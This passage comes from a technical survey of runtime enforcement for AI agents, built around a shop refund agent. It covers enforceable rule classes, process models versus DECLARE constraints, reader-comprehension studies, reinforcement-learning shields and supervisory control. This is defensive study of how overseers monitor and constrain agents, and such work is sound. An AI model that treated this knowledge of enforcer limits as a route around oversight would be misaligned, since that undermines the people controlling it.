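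A theorem in the 2003 paper already covers this situation. Under what Ligatti and colleagues call *precise* enforcement, the enforcer must release each event of a compliant run before it considers the next one. They say this is often the right standard for interactive programs that need a return value before they can continue. Under this standard, if the program can attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton, including those that can drop or add events, can enforce only safety properties. After ⟨approve, refund⟩, for example, the enforcer must release the refund at once because the agent may go on to confirm it, but if the run stops there, the output violates the rule. Ray's requirement that an enforcer release compliant tool calls without delay leads to the same limit.

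Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, nevertheless finds that monitors that return results can enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties. This is consistent with the theorem because rules in the newer model can also cover the enforcer's own responses. In an example from Ligatti and Reddy, a program requests a list of files, and the enforcer must pass the request on and remove hidden files from the answer. A trace that stops at the request violates this rule, but the enforcer can pass the request on without the program's help. It cannot supply a confirmation that only the agent can write.

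Buffering still works if the enforcer can give the agent a truthful and sufficient answer without carrying out the action. For a refund, the answer "queued until you send the confirmation" may be enough. An agent that edits files can work on a copy, where it gets real results, and the enforcer can apply the changes to the originals once the changes comply with the rule. An email that needs no reply can wait in an outbox.

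Buffering fails when the agent's next step depends on a response from outside. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program needs a reply to an email, so the enforcer cannot pretend to send the email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Buffering also fails when delay changes the action, as with a purchase at a price that is about to expire. Even a queued refund is risky because the payment system may reject it on release. The enforcer should therefore send the refund first and release the confirmation only if the payment succeeds. Returning an invented "refund completed" would let the agent continue, but the agent might then tell the customer in an ordinary chat message that the money is on its way.

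The theorem about precise enforcement also assumes that the agent can attempt any sequence of actions, but developers can restrict which sequences are possible. If they build the refund tool so that every successful refund triggers a confirmation, the enforcer can allow the refund immediately. Ligatti and colleagues describe a similar case in which a preparatory step adds code to a program to close all open resources at every exit. A truncation automaton can then let the program open a resource, even though the trace violates the rule until the resource is closed.

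### Events that an enforcer can see but not prevent

Schneider noticed that nobody can halt the clock, but his three conditions do not account for it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build the point into the theory by dividing events into those the enforcer can prevent, called *controllable*, and those it can *only observe*. They then give conditions that are sufficient as well as necessary. A mechanism that watches and halts can enforce a rule exactly when:

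- every violating trace has a prefix that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an only-observable event;
- a program can decide which finite traces are prefixes of compliant traces;
- the empty trace complies.

They illustrate the first condition with two rules about time, in which each passing unit of time is a *tick* event. One rule forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt. A login breaks this rule, and the enforcer can block logins, so the rule is enforceable. The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request, unless the system stops. A tick breaks this rule, and the enforcer cannot block ticks, so the rule is not enforceable, although both rules are safety properties in the usual sense.

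If the enforcer can only block actions, it can uphold the shop's rule "no refund within a day of a change of address" but not "a confirmation within an hour of every refund". The deadline makes the confirmation rule easier to monitor but not enforceable, because the enforcer cannot send the confirmation or block clock ticks. It cannot block customers' messages either, so it cannot uphold "the customer never withdraws a request after approval". It can uphold "no refund after the customer withdraws the request", because it can block the refund that would break the rule.

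An engineer can test a rule for this problem before deployment. In a deterministic automaton, the engineer looks for an event that the enforcer can observe but not block, and that leads from a compliant state to a violation. Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can always decide whether a rule expressed as a finite automaton or in linear temporal logic is enforceable, although the worst cases are computationally hard. If a rule fails the test, an enforcer might still avoid the violation by blocking an earlier event, but this prevents some compliant runs, and choosing which event to block requires a model of what the environment might do.

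Some enforcers can cause events as well as prevent them. In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) sort events into four classes by whether the enforcer can prevent them, cause them, do both or do neither. They call an event "controllable" only if the enforcer can do both, a narrower meaning than in Basin and colleagues' work.

| Class | Can the enforcer prevent it? | Can the enforcer cause it? | Example in the shop |
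|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | a confirmation written from a template |
| Suppressible | yes | no | a refund, if the enforcer has no payment credentials |
| Insertable | no | yes | an extra delay before the system handles a request |
| Observable | no | no | a message from the customer |

The earlier theories are special cases. Schneider's model treats every event as suppressible, and the edit-automata model treats every event as controllable in the narrower sense. Basin and colleagues' model includes some events that are suppressible and others that are observable.

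Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, apply a similar division to European data-protection law. They label events *observable*, *suppressable* or *causable*, and one event can have several labels. One of their rules requires that any use of a person's data comes after that person's consent. In their notation, slightly shortened:

ALWAYS (uses(app, data, user, purpose) IMPLIES ONCE consent(user, app, purpose))

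ONCE means "now or at some earlier point", and the rule applies to every application, data item, user and purpose. Before each use of the data, the application requests permission from the enforcer, which searches its log for a matching consent and blocks the use if it finds none. The enforcer only needs to observe consent, but it must be able to suppress the use. Enforceability therefore depends on how the system is built as well as on the rule. If the application read the database directly and reported the use afterwards, the same formula would be unenforceable, and a monitor could only record the breach.

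An enforcer can uphold a duty to erase someone's data only if erasure is causable, meaning that the application gives the enforcer a way to delete specific records. Blocking cannot enforce this duty. Hublet and colleagues' enforcer has access to a clock and can issue commands unprompted as well as in response to events, so it can act before a deadline passes. The one-hour deadline for confirmations also becomes enforceable if the enforcer can send the confirmation itself.

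An enforcer cannot stop a customer from sending a message, but it may be able to control what reaches the agent, even though incoming events are labelled "observable". *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* covers both incoming and outgoing events, and distinguishes *disabling*, *enabling* and *adapting* them. The enforcer disables an input by hiding the channel through which it would arrive. It adapts an input by changing the content, for example by removing a card number before the language model reads the message. It enables an input that the system is not ready to receive by accepting it and then discarding it. If a hidden input leaves the system waiting, the enforcer can insert a default one. For an agent, this could be a "service unavailable" result that ends its wait for a blocked tool.

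### Obligations that are still open when a session ends

A customer-service session may be about to end before the agent has sent the confirmation for a refund that the enforcer already allowed. The enforcer can then keep the session open, prompt the agent to send the confirmation, or send it itself.

To stop the agent from ending a session too early, the enforcer needs an *end* event that it can block. It can then uphold the rule G(refund → ((¬end) W confirm)), which says that after a refund, the session may not end until a confirmation has been sent. This is a safety property because a specific event, the premature *end*, violates it. Blocking that event prevents the agent from closing a session while a refund is unconfirmed, but it does not guarantee a confirmation, because the agent may do other things until it runs out of time or budget. The enforcer also cannot prevent the customer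 from disconnecting or the server from crashing.

Prompting means sending the agent a message such as "this refund still needs a confirmation". This guarantees nothing by itself, since the agent still chooses its next action, but it shows the agent what is missing and works well with a refusal to end the session. Checking before execution can also help. *Soteria* (2026), a system for language-model agents, checks that every successful path through an agent's plan contains the required follow-up actions, and checks again for open obligations when the task finishes. Kamath and colleagues prove that, in their own system, every execution that does not end in an error state complies with the rules.

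Only the third intervention can guarantee that the confirmation is sent. The enforcer fills in a template with the order number and the amount and sends it. To do this, the enforcer must have access to the mail system, keep running if the agent crashes, and detect the end of the session, perhaps through a timeout. It should also wait until the last possible moment, or the customer may receive two confirmations. Hublet and colleagues call a rule *transparently enforceable* if an enforcer can uphold it while intervening only when the rule would otherwise be violated.

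An enforcer can act in the agent's place only for duties it can carry out with the information it has. It can confirm an amount, but it cannot readily explain to a customer why the shop refunded less than she asked for. It can instead keep the session open and pass the case to a member of staff, which guarantees that someone receives the case but not that the customer gets an explanation.

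## How does a process model differ from a set of constraints?

The two refund rules forbid some sequences of events and leave everything else to the agent. Business procedures traditionally take the opposite form, a chart of the steps to follow. An enforcer can also use such a chart, by tracking each case's progress and blocking any action the chart does not allow at that point.

### Process models and their tokens

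BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation) is a widely used language for these charts. A circle marks the start, rounded boxes stand for tasks, and arrows lead from one task to the next. Diamonds mark where paths split or join. At a splitting diamond with an ×, the case takes exactly one of the outgoing arrows; at one with a +, it takes all of them in parallel. The refund process needs no diamonds because its tasks, *identify*, *approve*, *refund* and *confirm*, follow one another in a single sequence.

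A Petri net gives a computer exact rules for moving a case through a chart. It consists of places, transitions and tokens. Here each transition stands for an action, and the tokens lie in the places. The distribution of tokens, called a marking, records how far the case has come. Alman, Maggi and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Hybrid Process Specifications with Conflict Management*, use the standard definition. A transition t can fire if each of its input places holds enough tokens, and firing changes the number of tokens in every place p from M(p) to

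M′(p) = M(p) − F(p, t) + F(t, p),

where F(p, t) is the number of tokens that t takes from p and F(t, p) is the number it puts there.

The net for the refund sequence has five places in a row, p0 to p4, with one action between each adjacent pair. Each action moves a token from the place before it to the place after it. A single token starts in p0, so only *identify* can fire, which moves the token to p1. Then *approve* moves it to p2, *refund* to p3 and *confirm* to p4, where the case ends. If the agent attempts a refund while the token is in p1, the enforcer blocks the call because p2, the input place of *refund*, is empty.

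Several tokens can represent steps whose order does not matter. Suppose the shop requires both identification and approval before a refund but accepts them in either order. Its net then starts with two tokens, and a run might go like this:

| Event | Places holding a token afterwards | Actions that can come next |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | "to identify", "to approve" | identify, approve |
| approve | "to identify", "approved" | identify |
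| identify | "identified", "approved" | refund |
| refund | "refunded" | confirm |
| confirm | "done" | none |

*Refund* takes one token from "identified" and one from "approved", so it can occur only after both steps. In BPMN, a pair of + diamonds around *identify* and *approve* has the same effect. Nets can also contain silent transitions, which move tokens without any visible event. In the sequence model, a silent transition from p1 to p4 would let a case end properly when the customer only wanted to know where her parcel was.

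A trace complies with a net if its events can fire in that order and lead to the final marking, which here is a single token in "done". The trace ⟨approve, identify⟩ can fire but does not reach the final marking, so a monitor reports it as currently violated. A process model therefore requires an agent to finish as well as to stay on an allowed path, and blocking can enforce only the second requirement.

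### Constraints in DECLARE

DECLARE, formerly known as ConDec, is a language for writing processes as sets of constraints. Its users choose from a list of templates and fill in the names of actions. Each template stands for an LTLf formula, so authors need not write the logic themselves. Five of the templates are:

| Template | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| existence(a) | F a | a happens at least once |
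| absence 2(a) | ¬F(a ∧ X F a) | a happens at most once |
| precedence(a, b) | (¬b) W a | b cannot happen before the first a |
| response(a, b) | G(a → X F b) | after every a, b happens eventually |
| not coexistence(a, b) | ¬(F a ∧ F b) | a and b never happen in the same trace |

The approval rule is precedence(approve, refund), and the confirmation rule is response(refund, confirm). The extra X in the response formula makes no difference here, because a refund and a confirmation never happen at the same instant.

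Under the shop's rules, a single approval or confirmation can cover several refunds. Two stricter templates prevent this. *Alternate precedence* requires an approval before the first refund and a new one between each refund and the next, and *alternate response* requires a confirmation after each refund and before the next.

De Giacomo and colleagues call the traditional charts "closed" and DECLARE "open". A process model permits only the paths it contains, whereas a constraint set permits whatever it does not exclude. The difference matters most for actions that whoever wrote the model or constraints never considered. Suppose developers give the refund agent a new tool for issuing vouchers. Under the process model, the agent cannot use the tool until someone adds it to the chart. Under the two refund rules, the agent can issue vouchers immediately, with or without approval, because neither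 rule mentions them.

### Counting the permitted orders

If *identify*, *approve*, *refund* and *confirm* each happen exactly once, they can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. The sequence model permits one of them. The two refund rules together require *approve*, *refund* and *confirm* to come in that order, but *identify* can go anywhere, which leaves four:

1. identify, approve, refund, confirm
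2. approve, identify, refund, confirm
3. approve, refund, identify, confirm
4. approve, refund, confirm, identify

In the last two orders, the agent pays the refund before it identifies the customer. The shop surely wouldn't want this, but none of the constraints forbids it. Adding precedence(identify, refund) rules out both orders and leaves the same two that the net with two tokens allows. Adding precedence(identify, approve) instead leaves only the first order, the one in the sequence model.

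| Limits | Permitted orders |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| The two refund rules | 4 |
| The two rules, with identification before the refund | 2 |
| The two rules, with identification before approval | 1 |
| Sequence model | 1 |

The gap is much larger when actions can be repeated or left out. Of the 4⁴ = 256 possible traces of four events, the automaton for the two refund rules accepts 92, while the sequence model still accepts only one.

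The empty trace also satisfies both refund rules, but the sequence model rejects it because the token is still in p0. A constraint set therefore needs separate rules that require completion. For the shop, existence(refund) would be too strong, since many customers do not want a refund. The constraint response(approve, refund) is better because it requires a refund only when one has been approved.

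### The same automata from different descriptions

Process models and sets of constraints can each be strict or loose, so the count doesn't mean that process models are inherently stricter. A Petri net is *bounded* if some fixed number limits the tokens in every place, however long the net runs. A bounded net has finitely many markings, so a program can list them all and use them as the states of an automaton. A program can also convert LTLf formulas into automata, so a monitor can run either kind of description in the same way.

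The main difference is therefore how much work it takes to write, read and change a description. The sequence model is four boxes in a row. To reproduce it with constraints, an author can combine existence(refund), precedence(identify, approve), precedence(approve, refund) and response(refund, confirm), then add absence 2 for each of the four actions, which makes eight constraints. If the agent has other tools, the author must forbid those too.

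Translating the two refund rules into a process model is just as awkward. One way is to turn the automaton's three live states into places, with a single token moving between them. The "not yet approved" place needs three transitions and the other two need four each, for a total of eleven. The model also needs silent transitions to an end place. Every new tool that the rules do not restrict adds three transitions, one for each place, while the two formulas do not change.

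A new constraint can only remove allowed traces, while a new branch in a process model can only add them. A designer can therefore usually forbid another behavior by adding one constraint, but may have to rearrange a process model to do the same. To allow an exception, the designer can add a branch to the process model, but in a constraint set must find and weaken every rule that blocks it.

LTLf cannot express every finite-state process model because, as De Giacomo and colleagues note, it is strictly weaker than regular expressions. For example, if a chart contains a loop in which the agent checks the stock twice on each round, it accepts only traces with an even number of checks. No LTLf formula can require this, but a formula in LDLf, the extension that De Giacomo and colleagues use for rules about rules, can.

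The ready-made DECLARE templates are even more limited. In *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames*, Alman, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well the templates capture four common patterns in process models: a sequence, parallel branches, a choice of exactly one branch, and a choice of one or more branches. Each pattern had four versions, depending on whether the case could skip it or repeat it. For each of the 16 combinations, they built a Petri net, generated traces from it, used a program to find all the constraints that held in those traces, and compared the automaton built from those constraints with the net.

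Standard DECLARE reproduced 9 of the 16 combinations, including all the sequences, all the exclusive choices, and parallel branches that run exactly once. It failed on the others mainly because a DECLARE constraint applies to the whole trace. It can require two checks per case, for example, but not two checks per round of a loop. Adding two templates that each involve three actions raised the total to 14. One of them, *balanced enablement*, keeps the counts of two parallel actions within one of each other and allows the step after them only when the counts are equal. The two combinations that still failed were repeatable choices of one or more branches, where the constraints let one branch repeat indefinitely while another was still unfinished.

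### Where the equivalence stops

An unbounded net can count without limit, which no finite automaton can do. Suppose each refund adds a token to a place called "owed", each confirmation removes one, and the case may end only when "owed" is empty. This net accepts ⟨refund, refund, confirm, confirm⟩ and rejects ⟨refund, refund, confirm⟩. If nothing limits the number of refunds, the net has infinitely many markings. An automaton with a hundred states must eventually reach the same state for two different numbers of unconfirmed refunds, so it cannot distinguish them. LTLf cannot express the requirement either. If the shop allows at most five unconfirmed refunds at a time, only the counts from 0 to 5 are possible, and both an automaton and an LTLf formula can express the requirement.

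Data causes a similar problem, since a refund can have infinitely many possible amounts. The 2021 paper by Alman and colleagues solves it for rules that compare values only with fixed numbers. If a shop's rules mention only the amounts €100 and €500, a monitor doesn't need to distinguish €120 from €130, because every condition in the rules is either true for both or false for both. It only needs to record which of five regions an amount falls into: below 100, exactly 100, between 100 and 500, exactly 500, or above 500. In general, m constants produce 2m + 1 regions. The monitor treats each region as a true-or-false label, so the automaton remains finite.

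The method does not cover rules that compare two changing values, such as "the refund must not exceed the price paid", or rules that add up amounts. Developers can sometimes move the calculation out of the rule. For example, the payment software can check whether a refund exceeds the price and attach the answer to the event as yes or no. The monitor then relies on the payment software for a correct answer.

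### Running both kinds together

Many tasks have some parts with a fixed procedure and others with only a few prohibitions. Alman and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a monitor for such *hybrid* specifications, in which Petri nets with data and LTLf rules apply to the same trace. Its example is a patient with two illnesses:

- The guideline for peptic ulcer begins with a test for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. If the test is positive, the patient gets the antibiotic amoxicillin.
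- The guideline for venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein, offers three treatments. One is an anticoagulant therapy with the drug warfarin.
- A separate rule says that a patient must not get both amoxicillin and warfarin, because amoxicillin strengthens warfarin's effect and raises the risk of bleeding.

The two guidelines are Petri nets, and the rule about the two drugs is a DECLARE constraint. The monitor translates all three into automata. A net written for one illness has no transitions for the other illness's treatments, so it would normally reject them. The translation therefore adds loops that let each automaton ignore events its net does not use. The monitor then runs the three automata separately and as a single product automaton.

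Suppose the test is positive and the doctors choose anticoagulant therapy. The ulcer guideline now requires amoxicillin, the clot guideline requires warfarin, and the third rule forbids combining them. Each can still be satisfied on its own, but not all three together. The product therefore reports a permanent violation before the patient has received either drug, while the doctors can still decide which guideline or rule to break.

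To help with that decision, the monitor uses a cost for violating each part. In the example, breaking the rule about the two drugs is the most expensive. Breaking the ulcer guideline costs less, and breaking the clot guideline costs least because other anticoagulants exist. With illustrative costs of 10, 5 and 2, the calculation works as follows:

1. Each state of the product gets a current cost, the sum for all parts that would be violated if the case ended there.
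2. Each state also gets a best cost, which starts out equal to its current cost.
3. If any next state has a lower best cost, the state takes over that value. The program repeats this until nothing changes.

After the conflict, the lowest achievable penalty is 2, and the monitor recommends next events that keep it achievable, here giving amoxicillin and replacing warfarin. The product automaton has to remain larger than usual because a standard simplification would merge all permanently violated states into one, erasing the record of which parts were broken.

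The costs extend priority between two rules to any number of rules and nets. The result depends on their values, but the method includes no way to choose them. It recommends only the next event, not a complete plan, and the paper includes no trial on real treatment records.

The 2026 paper by Alman and colleagues applies the hybrid approach to an agent's frame, which it defines as a set of specifications, each with its own list of actions. Each specification is checked against a copy of the trace that keeps only the events on its list, and the frame accepts the trace if every specification accepts its copy. A process model therefore doesn't restrict actions outside its list, much as a DECLARE constraint allows anything it doesn't forbid, so a frame can combine process models and constraints freely.

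A version of the paper's example for the shop has three parts:

- a net for payment: *approve*, *refund*, *restock*, in that order;
- a net for correspondence: *confirm*, then *archive*;
- the constraint response(refund, confirm).

The agent can skip either net, but it must finish any net it starts and can go through each only once. If it completes both, *restock* can come before, between or after *confirm* and *archive*, which gives three permitted traces. The frame also accepts ⟨confirm, archive⟩ and the empty trace, so there are five in all.

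If the agent begins with *confirm*, however, it can no longer approve anything. An approval would commit it to a refund, which would require a later confirmation, and the correspondence net does not allow a second confirmation. This restriction is not written in any part of the frame and follows only from several rules combined. Researchers call this kind of restriction a *hidden dependency*.

Under the open reading, the frame also doesn't settle whether an action that appears on none of the lists, such as issuing a voucher, is allowed. The paper says that someone must decide whether to allow or forbid such actions, or else extend the frame to cover them. For an agent that can move money, forbidding them by default is safer.

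### How well do people understand each kind?

People have to read these limits before they can approve or correct them. Fahland, Luebke and colleagues (2009), in *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, predicted that process models would make it easier to answer questions about sequence, such as what can come directly after an approval, while constraints would make it easier to answer questions about circumstances, such as which combinations of events allow a case to end. They based this prediction on earlier research into how programmers understand code, and offered it as a theory to be tested by experiment.

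Pichler, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*, ran such a test with 28 students from Berlin and Innsbruck and analysed the data of 27. They prepared four processes, each as a BPMN chart and as an equivalent ConDec model. Each student saw two processes in each language and, for each process, answered four questions about sequence and four about circumstances. The actions had random letters as names so that nobody could guess the answers from knowledge of the business.

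| Language and type of question | Correct answers out of 4 | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| BPMN, sequence | 3.26 | 1.91 |
| ConDec, sequence | 2.61 | 2.21 |
| BPMN, circumstances | 2.87 | 2.06 |
| ConDec, circumstances | 2.44 | 2.79 |

Over both types of question, students averaged 3.06 correct answers in 1.98 minutes with BPMN, and 2.53 in 2.50 minutes with ConDec. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 for accuracy and 0.002 for time). Students did better with BPMN even on questions about circumstances, where constraints were predicted to have the advantage, and there was no statistical evidence that the gap between the languages depended on the type of question.

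The students knew process charts much better than constraints before the experiment, and a later analysis suggested that they were still learning to read constraints during it. Pichler and colleagues therefore call for repeating the experiment with people who know both equally well. The sample was also small, and the experiment tested only one language of each kind. The result is good evidence that people trained on charts read them better than constraints, and most people who would review an agent's limits today probably have that training. It is much weaker evidence about which kind is easier to learn.

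The notation may be one source of trouble, because DECLARE diagrams use boxes and arrows as BPMN does, but an arrow in DECLARE does not mean "do this next". *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (Haisjackl and Zugal, 2015) tested whether plain text would avoid the confusion. Nine students answered questions about two DECLARE models, one shown as a diagram and the other as lists of actions and constraints. They answered 79 percent of the questions correctly with diagrams and 74 percent with text. They also took longer with text, averaging 37 minutes against 28 for one model and 24 against 15 for the other. Readers of the text had to search several lists and combine the information in their heads.

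*Do Declarative Process Models Help to Reduce Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 75 people read business rules, some as text alone and others as the same text with DECLARE diagrams. Adding the diagrams lowered reasoning performance. This is compatible with the result of Haisjackl and Zugal, who replaced the diagram with lists of formal constraints, whereas the larger experiment added a diagram to a description in ordinary language. Together, the two studies suggest that a reviewer new to DECLARE should get the rules in ordinary sentences.

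Combinations of constraints are hard to read in both diagrams and text. In Haisjackl and Zugal's study, questions about two constraints between the same pair of actions had the lowest score with diagrams, 67 percent, and text did no better. Students correctly answered 94 percent of the questions about hidden dependencies with diagrams and 83 percent with text. Only 4 of the 55 wrong answers came from a missed hidden dependency, although another 10 came from overlooking an action or a constraint. The study had nine participants, so a few answers could change these percentages considerably. A reviewer who has to find an unwanted interaction without a hint also has a harder task than the students, because the questions directed them to particular parts of models with at most 24 actions and 25 constraints.

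Such an interaction is easy to create by accident. Suppose the shop adds absence 2(confirm) to the confirmation rule because customers complained about duplicate emails. After the first confirmation, the agent can make no further refunds, since each would need another confirmation. Both rules look reasonable on their own, and neither explicitly limits refunds.

Software can find these interactions more reliably than a reader can. The product automaton shows which events would make a permanent violation unavoidable, so a tool can display those events while someone edits the rules. In their 2026 paper, Alman and colleagues also suggest adding an implied restriction to the frame as another specification. For the shop, this would be `not succession(confirm, refund)`, which forbids any refund after a confirmation. Adding it does not change which traces the frame accepts, but it lets the shop's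 staff see the restriction and decide whether they want it.

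## How can an enforcer keep a learned component out of dead ends?

Some violations become unavoidable several events before they occur. An enforcer can use an automaton to detect this when the agent controls every later event. But many events are replies from outside systems, so an action's safety can depend on a reply that has not yet arrived.

### A refund that the agent cannot confirm

Suppose the shop tightens its confirmation rule so that after every refund, the mail service must report that it has delivered a confirmation before the session ends. An agent with an approval sends a refund, which breaks no rule, but the mail service is down and every attempt to send the confirmation returns an error. An enforcer that checks one action at a time can still stop the agent from ending the session, but it can't deliver the email or reverse the refund.

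The monitors described earlier would not have warned the shop, because they test only whether some continuation satisfies the rule. After the refund, such a continuation still exists, since the mail service might recover. To avoid the dead end, an enforcer must test whether the agent can reach a compliant ending no matter what the mail service does.

The session is a game in which the agent picks each call and the environment picks the reply. The agent can *check* whether the mail service is up, *refund*, *confirm* or *end* the session. We assume that once a check returns "up", the mail service works for the rest of the session. Until then, any check may return "down" and any confirmation may fail. The table shows where each call can lead.

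| State | check | refund | confirm | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, mail unchecked | idle, unchecked *or* idle, mail up | owing, unchecked | idle, unchecked | closed in order |
| Idle, mail up | idle, mail up | owing, mail up | idle, mail up | closed in order |
| Owing a confirmation, mail unchecked | owing, unchecked *or* owing, mail up | owing, unchecked | idle, unchecked *or* owing, unchecked | closed in breach |
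| Owing a confirmation, mail up | owing, mail up | owing, mail up | idle, mail up | closed in breach |

A program can work backwards from the good ending to find the states in which the agent can still guarantee compliance:

1. The set W starts with "closed in order" alone.
2. Both idle states join W, because *end* leads from them to "closed in order".
3. "Owing, mail up" joins W, because *confirm* is certain to lead to "idle, mail up".
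4. "Owing, unchecked" never joins. A check or a confirmation may leave the agent where it was, another refund certainly does, and *end* closes the session in breach.

Pre(W) is the set of states where at least one call leads into W whatever the reply. The program replaces W with W ∪ Pre(W) until W stops changing. The final set is the *winning region*.

The enforcer then permits a call only if every possible reply keeps the game inside the winning region. In "idle, unchecked", a refund leads outside the region, so the enforcer blocks it. It permits a mail check, since every reply stays inside, and once a check has returned "up", it permits the refund. The requirement to check the mail before a refund follows from the confirmation rule and the model of the mail service, although the shop never wrote it as a rule.

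### From the game to a shield

Computer scientists call this kind of calculation *reactive synthesis* when they use it to build a program that satisfies a rule whatever its environment does. A shield uses the same calculation, but it leaves the choice among the permitted actions to another program. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one as follows:

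1. An engineer writes a specification, here a safety property, and a program translates it into an automaton.
2. The engineer also writes an *abstraction* of the environment, a simplified automaton that must allow everything the real environment can do.
3. The program combines the two automata into a game.
4. It computes the winning region W.
5. In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where δ gives the next state.

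The main example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could then fill the tank. The specification doesn't include this 93-litre limit. The combined game has 602 states, even though the abstraction leaves out the heater, whose energy use the learning program has to minimise.

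For safety properties, the calculation usually runs in the other direction. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which starts with all states and repeatedly removes those from which the system cannot be sure of staying safe. The shop can use this procedure if it sets a deadline, such as delivery within three calls of the refund. "Owing, unchecked" then splits into three states, with three, two or one calls left. The procedure first removes the state with one call left, because that call may fail. It then removes the state with two calls left, because a failure there leads to the state just removed, and then the state with three, for the same reason. A refund before a mail check leads to the state with three calls left, so the shield blocks it, as before.

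The deadline also prevents the agent from putting off *confirm* forever. Without it, an agent in "owing, mail up" can keep checking the mail, and the shield permits this because every check keeps the game inside the winning region. With a deadline, the shield blocks everything except *confirm* when one call is left.

Corsi and colleagues note that every safety property an enforcer can uphold has a single most permissive enforcer, but obligations in general do not. In the mail example, an enforcer could limit the agent to one more check before the confirmation, or to a hundred more, and still guarantee compliance. An enforcer that allowed everything these enforcers allow would set no limit, so the agent could keep checking forever and never reach the confirmation.

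### Least restrictive supervisors

In the 1980s, the control engineers Ramadge and Wonham developed a similar construction, supervisory control theory, for systems such as production lines. As *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) explains, an engineer models the system to be controlled, called the *plant*, and states the requirements. A program then computes a supervisor that can disable only controllable events. In the shop, the agent's calls are controllable and the mail service's replies are not.

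The supervisor must also be *nonblocking*, meaning the system can always reach one of its designated end states. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) describes the usual method, which repeatedly removes blocking and uncontrollable states until none remain. The result is the least restrictive, or most permissive, supervisor.

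Nonblocking requires only that the system *can* reach an end state, so it is weaker than the guarantee in the mail game. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) distinguishes such a system from one that *will* reach an end state. In the state "owing, unchecked", the agent can still reach a compliant ending because a later confirmation may get through, so a nonblocking supervisor permits a refund before the mail check. It would forbid that refund only if the model included a permanent failure, such as a closed mail account, after which no compliant ending was possible.

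Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2017), in *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, formally connected the two fields, which had studied such problems largely separately. Translating between them is not straightforward. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, point out that a related requirement, that the supervisor and the plant must not block each other, is not a property of single traces. To capture this requirement, they had to reduce the supervisory problem to a special class of games.

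The choice between the two standards depends partly on how much harm an unlucky series of failures would do. The game-based standard suits an irreversible payment, while the nonblocking standard suits a task such as booking a table, where repeated failures do little harm and success may be impossible to guarantee.

### Shields around a reinforcement learner

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually adjusts its policy (how it chooses actions) to increase its reward. The program learns which actions are dangerous by trying them, so it needs protection during training as well as afterwards.

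The shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The learner can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one. For a language-model agent, preemptive shielding amounts to hiding unsafe tools before the model writes a call, and post-posed shielding amounts to refusing an unsafe call after the model has written it.

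Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for a learner to treat an action that a post-posed shield has rejected. The learner can assign the action a penalty, or it can credit the action with the reward its replacement earned. With the second option, the final policy may well contain unsafe actions, since the learner has no reason to avoid them. Penalties do not guarantee that it avoids them either, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

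Their experiments were small, even for 2017. They used two grid worlds, a simulated car driving around a block, the Atari submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Computing a shield took at most two seconds in the experiments where they report a time. The shielded learners never broke their safety rules, whereas the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielding also often sped up learning, but it didn't change the score in *Seaquest*. These results show that the construction works when an accurate model is easy to write, as it is for a grid or a tank.

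Later work confirmed that a learner comes to depend on its shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a two-player version of the game *Snake*. One agent trained with a shield won 698 test games without it and 906 with it. An agent trained without a shield won 870 games without one and 913 with one. Even when the shield penalized each blocked action, policies trained with a shield were less safe on their own in most of the experiments. A company should therefore not treat a shield as a training aid that it can later remove.

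### Risk thresholds and changing rules

A shield that rules out every possible violation can be too strict when outcomes are partly random. In *Snake*, the other player could almost always cause a collision by some unlikely series of moves. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute, for each available action, the probability of a violation within the next k steps if the agent then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks an action if this probability is above a threshold, but it always leaves at least the safest action available.

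Their shield does this calculation during the game, while the snake moves towards the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case. In a comparable earlier study, computing a shield for all situations in advance took about six hours when looking 10 steps ahead. An agent using a simple learning method won 96 of 100 games with its shield looking 15 steps ahead, while one that had trained and played without a shield won 54.

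With a finite horizon, the agent can again reach dead ends. Under the shop's three-call deadline, a look-ahead that covers the refund and the next two calls finds no violation, because the deadline passes on the third. Könighofer and colleagues accept that an agent may reach a state where every action is risky, and they recommend a horizon longer than the distance between two decisions. They also cannot bound how long the calculation takes, so the agent must be able to wait for it.

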